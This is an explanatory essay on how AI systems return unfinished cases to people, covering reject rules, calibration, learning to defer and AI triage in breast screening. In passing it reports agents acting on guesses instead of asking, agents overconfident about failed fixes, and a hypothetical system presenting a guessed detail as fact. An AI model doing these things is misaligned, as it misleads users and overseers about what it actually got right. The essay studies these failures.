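# How an AI should hand partially solved problems back to humans

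## What it means to hand back a partly solved problem

Many AI systems finish most of the cases they receive and fail on the rest. A case is one unit of work, such as a mammogram to read, a bug to fix or an email to turn into a calendar entry. By the time a system gets stuck, it has usually done something useful, such as finding half of the relevant records or writing a fix that passes eleven tests out of twelve. In a handback, the system returns the unfinished case to a person along with the work done so far. Designers can also choose simpler ways of stopping, and their choice affects how much time the person needs and which errors go undetected.

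The idea of handing back a partly solved problem is older than current AI. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz advised designers to prefer "doing less" but doing it correctly when the software is uncertain, and to assume that users will often want to complete or refine the result. The question has since moved from office software to AI agents, which are programs built on language models that take actions such as editing files or operating a browser. In *READY or Not* (2026), Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues observe that organizations rarely need an agent to work unattended and usually want a system in which it handles some of the work alone while people review, correct or take over the rest. Zhu and Cai reviewed research up to August 2026 in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) and found an escalation pattern but no settled protocol for passing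 the work to people.

Selective prediction, the study of systems that may decline to answer, offers limited help here because its usual formalism has no way to represent a partial solution. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), which applies selective prediction to identifying molecules, sets out that formalism using a predictor *f* and a selection function *g*. For an input *x*, the system outputs *f*(*x*) if *g*(*x*) = 1 and "abstain" if *g*(*x*) = 0.

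### Four ways to end an unfinished case

Suppose a system turns emails into appointments, and a colleague writes, "Shall we get lunch next week to go over the budget?" The system can extract the colleague's name, the subject and a likely hour, but not the day, because the email does not give one.

The system can answer anyway by picking Tuesday at noon, saving the appointment and reporting that the job is done. The entry looks like any correct entry in the calendar, so the user doesn't discover the mistake until Tuesday, at the restaurant.

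The AI can make a bare refusal, which means it stops and reports only that it stopped. The user sees a message that the system could not create the appointment, then has to find the email again and do everything by hand.

In a bare handover, the system passes the original case to a person without including its own work or opinion. For example, an email opens next to an empty appointment form. The user doesn't have to search for the email, but still has to read it and fill in the form.

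In a handback, the form opens with the name, subject and noon start time filled in. The day is left blank, with a label marking the gap, and the calendar shows next week. The user clicks Thursday and saves.

Horvitz's own prototype, LookOut, did much of this inside Microsoft Outlook. It parsed the open email, filled in as much of an appointment as it could and let the user edit its guesses before saving. If it could not identify a date and time, it displayed a wider span of the calendar, such as a week. Horvitz noted that even a wrong guess left the user in roughly the right place to correct it.

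A handback therefore needs an intermediate state to return and some way to change it. The intermediate state is whatever the system has produced on the way to an answer, such as the completed fields of a form, tracked points, proved lemmas, edited files or test results. In *CrabOS* (2026), a design for an operating system that people and AI share, a smooth handoff depends on both having access to the state required to continue the task. A handoff note can accompany that state, and *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) proposes that the note list known effects and remaining obligations, among other things.

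Editing tools let a person change the intermediate state and have the system continue from there. Microsoft's *Pattern 9B*, a guideline for interface designers, recommends letting users edit every part of an output that is wrong or partly wrong. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) adds that users should not have to remember the system's earlier status to step in, and that they need a simple way to undo what it did. It is just as important that the system can build on the user's edits. In *Synth2Track Editor for Efficient Match Animation* (2025), a tool for tracking actors in film footage, the user marks a few landmarks on a partly detected body and the model produces new detections for the rest, so the user has fewer corrections to make by hand.

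Agents often answer anyway, even when they have other options. *DeskCraft* (2026) tested agents on professional desktop software and included tasks similar to the lunch email, where the agent had to ask the user for missing information. The two models compared, GPT-5.4 and Kimi-K2.6, did worst on these tasks. They could ask the user but often acted on their first guess instead.

### A thousand cases

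The running example is a hypothetical system that receives 1,000 cases, finishes 900 and returns 100 to people. Its coverage, the share of cases it finishes without a person, is 90%. Nine of the 900 finished cases (1%) are wrong. Each is a silent error, a wrong result that the system presents as finished and does not flag.

*Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) defines coverage as the fraction of cases in which the system's answer goes through automatically, rather than the case going to a person. It counts a silent error each time an answer that goes through automatically is wrong.

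The numbers are invented, but real systems show the same pattern. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) reports that a model answered 7.3% of 1,218 test prompts incorrectly. Among the 975 answers in which the model was most confident, 25 (2.6%) were wrong. The 427 most confident answers contained no errors, but a user who accepted only those would have had to handle the other 791 prompts another way.

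A better handback improves what happens to the 100 returned cases, but it doesn't help with the nine silent errors, because the system doesn't return those cases to anyone. How the system ends its attempts can still increase the number of silent errors. If it answered the 100 hard cases instead of returning them, and got them all wrong, there would be 109 silent errors instead of nine.

Running the system again may not expose them either. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) compared coding agents' repeated attempts at the same tasks and found that the wrong fixes were nearly identical from run to run. The agent misread the problem the same way each time. Using a second model helps only partly. GPT-5 and Llama 4 both failed silently on about half of the tasks where at least one of them did.

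### When partial work saves time

For the returned cases, the basic test is one of time. Partial work helps only if the time to understand it, check it and repair it is less than the time to start afresh:

understand + check + repair < start afresh

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) describes a thought experiment in which an analyst takes ninety minutes to write a one-page brief by hand, using figures from three companies' filings. Given an AI draft, the analyst checks it against the filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in thirty-four minutes. A colleague reads the same draft, likes it and finishes in six. The colleague looks faster only because they skipped the check, and their brief still contains both wrong figures.

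Researchers have measured how much time a partial solution saves in translation. In *Assessing Post-editing Effort in the English-Hindi Direction*, Ahsan, Mujadia and Sharma (2021) had professional translators alternate between translating from scratch and editing a machine draft. Editing took 63% less time.

Across many cases the condition becomes harder to meet, because people pay for understanding and checking every time and get the benefit only when the work turns out to be usable. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, a set of professional tasks that OpenAI assembled from 44 occupations, provide the numbers to work this through. Their experts needed 404 minutes on average to do a task unaided and 109 minutes to review a model's draft. Suppose the expert reviews one draft, uses it if it is better than the expert's own work would have been, and otherwise does the whole task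 alone. If *w* is the share of usable drafts, the expected time is:

model's time + 109 + (1 − *w*) × 404

GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes per draft, and 39% of its drafts were usable in this sense. The total is 360 minutes, which saves the expert about 45 minutes. For GPT-4o, an older model, 12.5% of drafts were usable and the total is 464 minutes, an hour longer than the expert would have taken without the model.

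These were complete drafts rather than handbacks, and the formula treats a failed draft as worthless. Lijo varied that assumption. GPT-5 makes the expert 1.12 times as fast if every failed draft needs a full redo, and 3.56 times as fast if repairs take no time. The only difference between the two cases is how much of a failed draft the expert can keep, which is what a good handback addresses. Even with GPT-4o, the expert would take no longer than working alone if failed drafts left 336 minutes of work instead of 404.

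The same assumption appears in theoretical work. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task, delegate it, or delegate it and check the result. In the main model, a worker who detects an error redoes the task independently of the AI's output. The paper treats redoing only part of the task as an extension.

Counting only minutes also leaves out any errors the person misses when repairing a case. Lijo suggests dividing the minutes saved per task by the extra errors per task. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks, it saves time overall only if an error takes less than 600 minutes to deal with later. A misplaced lunch would easily take less than that, but measuring a missed tumour in minutes makes little sense.

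### The argument in five premises

The case for handbacks over bare refusals and bare handovers rests on five premises:

1. The system can tell which cases it cannot finish.
2. Its partial work saves the person effort.
3. It reports truthfully what is unfinished.
4. The person can find the errors in the partial work.
5. The person keeps the skill to finish.

The case fails in any setting where one of its five premises fails. If each premise held in nine settings out of ten, independently of the others, all five would hold in only about six out of ten.

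Knowing which cases to return is a separate ability from getting cases right. Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 agent systems on 750 audits of patient records. Two of the systems were almost equally accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5%, but reaching 76% reliability required people to review 39.2% of the first system's cases and 29.6% of the second's.

The premise about saved effort restates the break-even condition, and it can hold even when the premise about truthful reporting fails. If the system in the lunch example fills in Tuesday and presents it as the colleague's own suggestion, the user saves typing but ends up with the wrong day. Developers can at least ask for honest reporting. In one prompt, Patwardhan and colleagues told the model to produce as close to a complete solution as possible and to mention any part it could not solve, which amounts to requesting a handback. Whether models follow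 such instructions is an empirical question.

Truthful reporting covers only the gaps that the system has detected. The parts it treats as finished may also contain mistakes, which the person has to find. If the person misses one, the handback produces an error much like the nine silent ones, except that a person has now approved it. The last premise is that, over months and years, the system takes the 900 cases on which people used to practise and sends them the 100 that it found too hard.

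The best alternative to handing back partial work depends on which premise fails. If checking the partial work takes more effort than it saves, or if people cannot see its errors, they may be better off getting the problem without it. If they have lost the skill to finish, getting the problem without the partial work leaves them even worse off, and the remedy has to come from training or staffing.

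### Four fields of evidence

The evidence comes mainly from four fields, which differ in how much of the intermediate state a person can see and change. In film, camera tracking, or "matchmoving", means working out the real camera's position and lens, then, as Maestri (2001) described it, matching a virtual camera to it frame by frame. In breast screening, radiologists check X-ray images for signs of cancer, and an AI system can decide some cases and leave the uncertain ones to them. Proof assistants are programs that check each step of a mathematical proof, and they can list exactly which statements remain unproved. Coding agents change a software project's files, and Zhu and Cai point out that this work is unusually easy to inspect because a person can read the changes, run the tests and often reverse what failed.

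## Deciding which cases to return

To return the right cases, a system must estimate how likely it is to be wrong on each one and have a rule for acting on that estimate. The rule is the easier part, and engineers worked it out in the 1950s for machines that read printed characters and passed doubtful ones to a person.

### Chow's rule

Suppose that a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing, and returning a case costs *d*, a number between 0 and 1 that stands for the person's time. If the system's answer has a chance *p* of being wrong, answering costs *p* on average. The system should therefore return the case when

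*p* > *d*

and answer it otherwise. This is Chow's rule. C. K. Chow had shown in 1957 that no other rule returns fewer cases for the same error rate, and Chow (1970), in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, worked out how errors and returned cases trade off against each other.

In practice, *d* is the loss from returning a case divided by the loss from an error. If a wrongly scheduled lunch wastes an hour and completing a returned appointment takes a minute, *d* is 1/60. The system should then save an appointment by itself only if it is more than 98% likely to be right.

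The 1,000 cases of the running example might break down like this:

| Cases | Chance that the system is wrong | Expected errors if it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.5% | 3 |
| 300 | 2% | 6 |
| 60 | 20% | 12 |
| 40 | 60% | 24 |

Applying Chow's rule with different values of *d* gives:

| *d* | Returned cases | Coverage | Silent errors | Error rate among finished cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0 | 100% | 45 | 4.5% |
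| 0.3 | 40 | 96% | 21 | 2.2% |
| 0.1 | 100 | 90% | 9 | 1.0% |
| 0.01 | 400 | 60% | 3 | 0.5% |

Raising coverage also raises the error rate, so a designer who wants fewer silent errors has to accept lower coverage and return more cases for each further error prevented. Returning the 40 worst cases prevents 24 errors, which is fewer than two cases per error. Returning the next 60 prevents 12 more, at five cases per error, and returning the 300 after that prevents another six, at 50 cases per error. Chow proved that the number of cases returned per error prevented always rises in this way under the optimal rule.

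He also found that a designer can calculate the error rate without identifying any errors. In the table, the system finishes 600 cases once *d* passes 0.5% and another 300 once it passes 2%. Multiplying the number of cases in each group by its threshold gives 3 + 6 = 9 errors. This way of counting silent errors works only if the system's estimates of *p* are accurate.

### Calibration

A system is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error. Researchers group answers by confidence, measure the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving more weight to groups with more answers. A perfectly calibrated system scores zero.

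Chow's rule can work with imperfect calibration. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with *d* = 0.2, where the system only has to determine whether its answer is more than 80% likely to be right. The decision is the same whether the true probability is 88% or 96%. Errors in the estimate do harm when they put it on the wrong side of the threshold.

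Suppose the system in the running example is overconfident and reports a fifth of its true chance of error. With *d* = 0.1, it should return the 60 cases with a 20% chance of error, but it estimates that chance at 4% and finishes them. Coverage rises from 90% to 96%, and silent errors rise from 9 to 21. This looks like progress to a manager who sees only how many cases reach the staff. The overconfidence is easy to correct because the system still ranks the cases correctly. A designer who checks a sample of finished cases can discover the factor of five and lower the threshold to 2%.

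Overconfidence does more damage when it affects only some cases. Suppose the system cannot distinguish 30 of the 40 worst cases from the 600 easiest, and gives them all a 0.5% chance of error. It finishes those 30 and gets about 18 wrong. Any threshold that returns those 30 would also return the 600 easy cases. Researchers measure how well a system separates its successes from its failures by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A difference in this ability would explain why Chatrath and colleagues' two equally accurate agent systems needed people to review such different shares of their cases.

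Unfamiliar cases are one source of bad estimates. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) distinguishes ambiguous inputs from those that resemble little or nothing in the training data. A smudged character that could be a 3 or an 8 is ambiguous, and a reading machine will probably split its confidence between the two. A letter from an alphabet outside its training data may resemble an 8 and get a confident answer, so the machine needs a separate check for novelty. Estimated probabilities can contain errors even without novel inputs. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's single threshold is no longer optimal when they do, and proposed a separate threshold for each class.

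### Whether language models can predict their own failures

For an AI agent, *p* is the chance that a whole task will fail, perhaps after dozens of steps. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* that calibration matters especially for agents, because a misjudged decision to continue, check or ask for help affects every later step. They blame poor calibration partly on right-or-wrong scoring, which rewards guessing over admitting uncertainty.

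Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested whether models act sensibly on their estimates. They offered each model nine coding contracts in turn, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. The model had an even chance of succeeding at each job, so accepting everything would earn nothing on average. GPT-4.1 stayed overconfident and roughly broke even. Claude Sonnet 3.5 made a profit by cutting back to about half of the contracts after seeing some of its failures, though it got no better at telling which jobs it could do. All the models made roughly rational choices given their estimates, but the estimates were too high. This suggests that the difficulty lies in estimating *p* rather than in applying a rule like Chow's.

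Newer models had the same problem on harder tasks. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had agents attempt 100 software tasks, then asked a second agent built on the same model how likely each finished fix was to be correct. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates averaged 73%, but only 35% of its fixes were correct. The figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.58, so returning the least confident cases would have been little better than returning cases at random.

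When told to look for bugs, the reviewing agent confidently predicted success for 45% of failed fixes, down from 72% without that instruction. GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence fell equally for good and bad fixes, so a designer could get the same improvement by moving the confidence threshold. The other two models' confidence fell more for bad fixes, but 100 tasks were too few to rule out chance.

Results are better for research questions, provided the agent is allowed to finish. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open-weight models search the web for answers and state their confidence at every step. Confidence at the last step separated right from wrong answers well, with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, none of the signals they tested exceeded 0.60. Agents often abandoned one line of search for another, so their confidence halfway through often referred to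 a line they later dropped. On one set of questions, 87% of runs contained at least one switch. Kaddour and colleagues also found that mid-task doubts carried little information. Claude's confidence fell during 97% of its runs, by about as much in successful runs as in failed ones.

Late warnings waste computing time, but they are more useful for handbacks than for bare refusals, because an agent that detects its failure only at the end has already produced all the work it can hand back. Li and colleagues recommend using the final confidence to decide whether to restart. The same signal could instead trigger a handback, which would keep the work that a restart discards.

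Training can improve the estimates. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, gave a small model a reward of 1 − (*c* − *Y*)² at each step, where *c* is its stated confidence and *Y* is 1 if the run eventually succeeds and 0 if it fails. The average reward is highest when *c* equals the true probability of success. In simulated household tasks, calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The trained agent could predict well from the first step which tasks it would fail, but it was much less able to tell a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task. The first ability is more useful for deciding what to return, since the second mainly helps with deciding when to try again. It is unclear how far the result extends beyond small models and simulated environments. In two of the three environments, a predictor that used only the step number and the length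 of the output did at least as well as the trained confidence on recorded runs.

### When a person would do better

Chow's rule assigns the same cost to every returned case, as if people always got them right. In reality people also make mistakes, often on the same cases as the system. Learning to defer takes this into account by using records of how people actually decided. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train a classifier *h*, which gives answers, together with a deferral rule *r*, which equals 1 when the system leaves a case to the person and 0 when it answers. If *y* is the correct answer and *m* is the person's, the joint loss is

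*L*(*h*, *r*) = E[ 1{*h*(*x*) ≠ *y*} · 1{*r*(*x*) = 0} + 1{*m* ≠ *y*} · 1{*r*(*x*) = 1} ]

Here E is the average over cases, and 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 if it is false. Each case can add one error to the total, which is the system's if it answers and the person's if it defers. The loss is lowest when the system defers exactly those cases on which the person is at least as likely to be right. If the person's time costs *c*(*x*), the system should defer when

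chance that the system is wrong > chance that the person is wrong + *c*(*x*)

If the person never errs and every case takes the same time, this becomes Chow's rule again.

It may therefore be best for the system to keep the cases it gets wrong most often. The system gets 24 of the 40 hardest cases (60%) wrong. Suppose that people would also get 24 of them wrong, perhaps because the documents are illegible. Returning those cases would leave the total at 45 errors across all 1,000 cases. Suppose also that people would get only three of the other 60 difficult cases wrong, compared with the system's 12. Returning those 60 and letting the system answer the 40 would reduce the total to 36.

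This arithmetic gives a silent error the same weight as a mistake by a person who knew the case was doubtful. If nobody can read a document, a hospital or court would probably prefer to be told so. Mozannar and Sontag's general formula can weight the system's errors and the person's differently, so a designer can give silent errors more weight. But their system still has to either answer or defer, and a bare refusal may be right when neither the system nor the person can solve a case.

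How developers train a system also affects which cases are hard for it. Mozannar and Sontag describe a population with two groups. An expert classifies the larger group perfectly, while the classifier can only draw a straight line between categories. A classifier trained on both groups probably fails to separate the categories in either. It does better if it learns only the smaller group and defers the larger one to the expert, even though this means returning most of the cases.

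In their example, the expert can classify part of the larger group only by using information that the system lacks. Such information can justify deferral even when the system is well calibrated. The user in the lunch example may know that the colleague is away on Tuesday, which the email doesn't reveal. The system lacks this knowledge, but records of past decisions can show where it tends to matter. If users keep changing the day for one colleague but never for another, the system can learn to ask about the first.

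Limited human time has a similar effect to a higher *c*(*x*). If the staff can take 60 cases a day, the system should rank cases by how much a person would reduce the expected error and return the top 60. If cases take different amounts of time, it should rank them by reduction per minute. A case the system would return on a quiet day may therefore go through automatically on a busy one.

### What to send with the case

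In the standard model of learning to defer, the person's answer *m* depends on the original case and on what the person already knows. The system contributes nothing except the decision to defer, so every returned case is a bare handover. To represent a handback, the loss has to include whatever the system sends along, *a*(*x*):

*L*(*h*, *r*, *a*) = E[ 1{*h*(*x*) ≠ *y*} · 1{*r*(*x*) = 0} + (1{*m*(*x*, *a*(*x*)) ≠ *y*} + *c*(*x*, *a*(*x*))) · 1{*r*(*x*) = 1} ]

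Both the person's chance of error and the time they need now depend on *a*, so *a* affects which cases are worth returning. Suppose that the human cost is 0.3 for a bare handover and 0.1 for a handback, which takes a third of the time. By the earlier table, the system should then return 100 cases instead of 40. Silent errors fall from 21 to 9, and the total human cost falls from 12 to 10. A better handback can therefore reduce silent errors by making it worthwhile to return more cases. The calculation assumes that people make no more mistakes with the partial work than without it.

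Combining what the system and the person know can also work better than choosing one of them to decide. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) constructs a problem where the machine sees one piece of information and the expert sees another. Each is right half the time, so any rule for choosing which of them decides is also right half the time. A predictor that uses both pieces of information does better. In a simple case of this kind, a lock opens only if two switches are in the same position, so someone who can see only one switch has to guess whether it will open.

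*Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a model that identifies birds by first judging intermediate features, which might include wing colour. It can leave a single feature to a person and then use the person's answer to complete the identification, so they don't have to take over the whole case.

Sending more is not always better. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I stay or should I show?*, define the value of information for a case as

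VoI(*x*) = *r*₀(*x*) − *r*₁(*x*)

where *r*₀ is a person's expected error without the extra information and *r*₁ is their expected error with it. The best policy shows the information only when this value is positive and, if the budget is limited, only for the cases where it is highest. Suppose the appointment system can't tell which of two colleagues named Anna an email refers to. A user who fills in the name alone makes a mistake 2% of the time, but a user who sees the wrong Anna already filled in misses it often enough to raise the average error to 10%. The value is −8 percentage points, so the system should leave the name blank, even if it fills in the subject and the hour.

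The system has to estimate these values, and bad estimates can make a selective policy worse than never showing anything. Giacchetta and colleagues prove a limit on that loss, which depends on how large the estimation errors are and how often the policy shows information.

Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, extend the problem to several experts and several kinds of advice, each with a fee. They prove that the best policy first finds the most useful advice, if any, for each expert, and then picks the expert with the lowest expected loss plus fees. Advice is worth sending only if it reduces the expert's expected loss by more than its fee. Because the system can always send nothing, having advice available never makes the best policy worse.

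The right person for a case can therefore depend on the notes that come with it. Suppose an error costs 1. A senior employee who is wrong 10% of the time and costs 0.10 has a total cost of 0.20, while a junior who is wrong 25% of the time and costs 0.02 has a total of 0.27. Without notes, the case should go to the senior. Now suppose notes that cost 0.03 to read reduce the junior's error rate to 8% but the senior's only to 9%. The junior's total falls to 0.13 and the senior's rises to 0.22, so the case should go to the junior, with the notes.

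Montreuil and colleagues also prove that a natural way of training such a system can fail. A developer might train one component to choose the expert and another to choose the advice, and multiply their losses. Suppose the first expert's expected loss is 0.10 without advice and 0.90 with it, while the second's is 0.20 either way. The best choice is the first expert without advice. With one common type of loss function, however, training compares the experts by 2√(*uv*), where *u* and *v* are an expert's expected losses without and with advice. The first expert scores 0.60 and the second 0.40, so the system picks the second. In a workplace, a person who works well from the original case would lose it to a colleague because that person would have worked badly from the system's notes, even though nobody intended to send them. Montreuil and colleagues propose a training method that avoids this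 by directly estimating the expected loss of each combination of expert and advice.

The method had the lowest average cost in tests on checking factual claims and detecting fraud, though its lead was small. On claim checking at one level of fees, its average cost was 0.576, against 0.584 for the standard alternative. The experts in these tests were other models, and the system chose the advice before seeing its content. But in a handback, the system already has the partial work and can assess its quality, for example by counting how many tests a fix passes. The fee is then mostly the time the person spends reading and checking, and experiments have to measure the person's chance of error with and without the partial work. Giacchetta and colleagues' method requires at least two people to decide each case in the training data, one who sees the extra information and one who does not.

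## Returning uncertain scans to radiologists

Breast screening is a large-scale test of the first premise, that a system can identify the cases it cannot finish. Screening programmes examine hundreds of thousands of healthy women, and biopsies and later diagnoses reveal many of the mistakes.

Most organized breast-screening programmes in Europe rely on double reading. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes the process in Germany, where two radiologists independently examine four X-ray images of each woman, two of each breast. If either sees something suspicious, the two radiologists discuss the case with a head radiologist in a consensus conference. If the suspicion remains, the programme recalls the woman for further tests. Of every 1,000 women in the study, radiologists recalled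 about 42, about 10 had a biopsy and six turned out to have cancer.

Two specialists therefore spend most of their time on normal scans. Breast radiologists are scarce in many parts of the world (Yao and Chae, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*). Double reading also misses cancers. The German programme detected only about 70% of them between 2011 and 2016, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. Doctors diagnose many of the rest between screening rounds, as interval cancers.

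### Three ways to divide the work

An AI system can decide how many radiologists read each scan. In the Swedish MASAI trial, software called Transpara gave every scan a risk score from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* explains that one radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists received the whole scan, and according to Lund University the software also marked suspicious findings on the images. Because a person read every scan, the software's coverage, meaning the share of scans it decided alone, was zero.

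In decision referral, the AI decides the cases it is confident about and refers the uncertain ones to radiologists. In 2022, Leibig and colleagues tested this on past scans and got better results than the AI or the radiologists did alone. In 2023, researchers at Google presented CoDoC, which learned from past cases when to rely on an AI's score and when to leave the decision to a clinician, much like the deferral rules of Mozannar and Sontag.

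Eisemann and colleagues report that the German PRAIM study used a cautious version of decision referral in which radiologists still read every scan. Vara's software gave each scan a score between 0 and 1. About 57% of scans scored low enough for a "normal" tag, which radiologists could see in their worklist. For the 1.5% with the highest scores, the software prepared an alert but did not show it at first. The remaining 42%, the uncertain scans, had neither, so their referral was close to a bare handover. Radiologists could infer from the missing tag that the AI had not found the scan clearly normal, but the software didn't explain why.

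In autonomous reporting, the AI closes the cases it classifies as normal without sending radiologists the scan or a draft report. Oxipit's *Improve Diagnostic Quality* describes one such product, ChestLink, which issues final reports on chest X-rays that show no abnormality. Constantin's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Vara obtained the first European certification for doing this in breast screening. Mammograms the AI does not close still go to at least one radiologist.

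Systems differ in what they provide with the remaining scans. In the Spanish AITIC study, radiologists read them with AI support, according to ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026). *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences* describes a chest X-ray programme in Singapore that keeps a radiologist on every case and displays a heat map beside a table of suspected abnormalities.

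The three mammography studies compared their designs with ordinary double reading. In each pair of figures, the result with AI comes first:

| Study | Women | Cancers found per 1,000 | Recalls per 1,000 | Reduction in readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | 105,934 | 6.4 / 5.0 | 22 / 20 | 44% |
| PRAIM | 461,818 | 6.7 / 5.7 | 37 / 38 | None, as radiologists read every scan |
| AITIC | 31,301 | 7.3 / 6.3 | 55 / 48 | 64% |

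MASAI's recall figures cover only its first 80,033 participants, and PRAIM's rates include a large statistical adjustment.

### Risk scores in Sweden

The MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) trial randomly assigned women to AI-supported reading or ordinary double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. In an early safety analysis, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that this difference narrowly missed statistical significance and that 1.5% of women in both groups had a false alarm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, gives later figures of 6.4 with AI and 5.0 without, a 29% increase. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings with AI, which implies that about nine in ten scans in that group went to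 a single radiologist.

Screening also picks up tumours that would never have caused harm, so finding more cancers doesn't prove that fewer are missed. MASAI's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial met its goal of showing that AI would not raise the rate by more than 20%, but the true effect could still be anything from a large reduction to a modest increase. Larger studies may give a more precise answer. Britain's National Health Service began recruiting for one, EDITH, in December 2026 and will invite nearly 700,000 women, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer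 screening trial* (2026).

Gommers and colleagues also found that screening caught 80.5% of all cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group, with a specificity of 98.5% in both. Sensitivity counts every extra detection as a success, which makes these figures look more decisive than the interval cancer results. AI-supported reading found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers would not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Some would have been found at that screening, and others might never have caused harm. The European panel is optimistic because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes.

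Transpara was better at flagging cancers that radiologists found than cancers they missed. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* applied the software to past scans from Norway. The version used in MASAI gave the top score to 87% of the cancers that screening had detected, but to only 45% of the interval cancers. A newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the screen-detected cancers, but still only 45% of the interval cancers. Some interval cancers only start to grow after the scan, so no system could have detected them. Still, MASAI's rule would have sent more than half of the interval cancer scans to one radiologist instead of two.

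### Decision referral in Germany

PRAIM ran at 12 screening sites from July 2021 to February 2023. Its 119 radiologists chose, scan by scan, whether to use Vara's software or their usual viewer. The AI group was the 260,739 women for whom at least one of the two radiologists used Vara's software, and the other 201,079 women were the control group.

The software was good at recognizing normal scans. It tagged 262,055 scans as normal across both groups, and radiologists found cancer in 45 of them, or one in 5,800. They found cancer in one in 70 of the other scans. This strongly supports the first premise for a system that only has to recognize clearly normal scans, although neither figure includes cancers that everyone missed.

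The alert for highly suspicious scans, which Vara calls the safety net, works in four steps:

1. The radiologist reads the scan without any marks.
2. If the radiologist judges it normal but the AI's score is very high, a warning appears.
3. The software marks the suspicious region on the images.
4. The radiologist looks again and either changes the assessment or rejects the warning.

Showing the warning only after the radiologist has formed an opinion is meant to limit automation bias. It also spares radiologists from looking at marks on findings they have already noticed.

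In the AI group, 3,959 scans scored high enough to trigger the safety net. Radiologists saw the warning on 2,233 of them and changed their assessment on 1,077. Those changes led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, 142 of them invasive. These cancers were 12% of all those found in the AI group, and Eisemann and colleagues say that screening would otherwise have missed them. Of the 541 recalls, 38% led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with 14.5% of all recalls in the group.

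Another 61 of the 204 were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of cancer that is confined to the milk ducts and does not always become dangerous. The 1,156 warnings that radiologists rejected are harder to judge. Some rejections will have spared healthy women a recall, and others may have caused a cancer to be missed. Eisemann and colleagues expect two to three years of follow-up to show how many cancers were missed.

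The 204 diagnoses amount to 0.8 per 1,000 women, which is most of PRAIM's reported gain of one cancer per 1,000. This suggests that the benefit came mainly from scans on which the AI was confident and the radiologist disagreed, rather than from uncertain scans. A system that only returned its doubtful cases would have lacked this benefit, because it would not have alerted radiologists when it confidently disagreed with their readings.

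PRAIM was not randomized, and the radiologists' choices distorted the comparison. Many used Vara's viewer to read the scans tagged "normal", then switched to their usual software for the rest. They switched because Vara's viewer initially couldn't enlarge all four images together, and annotations made in one viewer did not display properly in another during consensus conferences. Because of this switching, 59% of scans in the AI group had the normal tag, against 53% in the control group.

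Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by giving more weight to comparable scans, based on which radiologists read them and whether the AI had tagged them as normal. The correction raised the AI group's detection rate from 6.4 to 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women and lowered the control group's from 6.0 to 5.7. It changed the recall comparison even more, from a rate 16% higher with AI (44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4) to one slightly lower. When they ran the same analysis on a placebo intervention, they found almost no effect, as expected, but the margin of error was about ten percentage points either way. The safety net's 204 cancers are more reliable evidence because they were counted directly, without weighting.

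Radiologists also spent an average of 39 seconds on tagged scans, compared with 67 on the others. This does not show that tagging saved time, because normal scans are probably quicker to read anyway and the researchers could not time the control group.

### Scans that no radiologist reads

If radiologists already hurry through scans tagged as normal, a programme might save more reading time by not showing them those scans. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that doing this in PRAIM would have given radiologists 57% fewer scans to read, and the AI group would still have had 16.7% more detected cancers than the control group. Recalls would have been 15% lower, because unread scans cannot cause false alarms.

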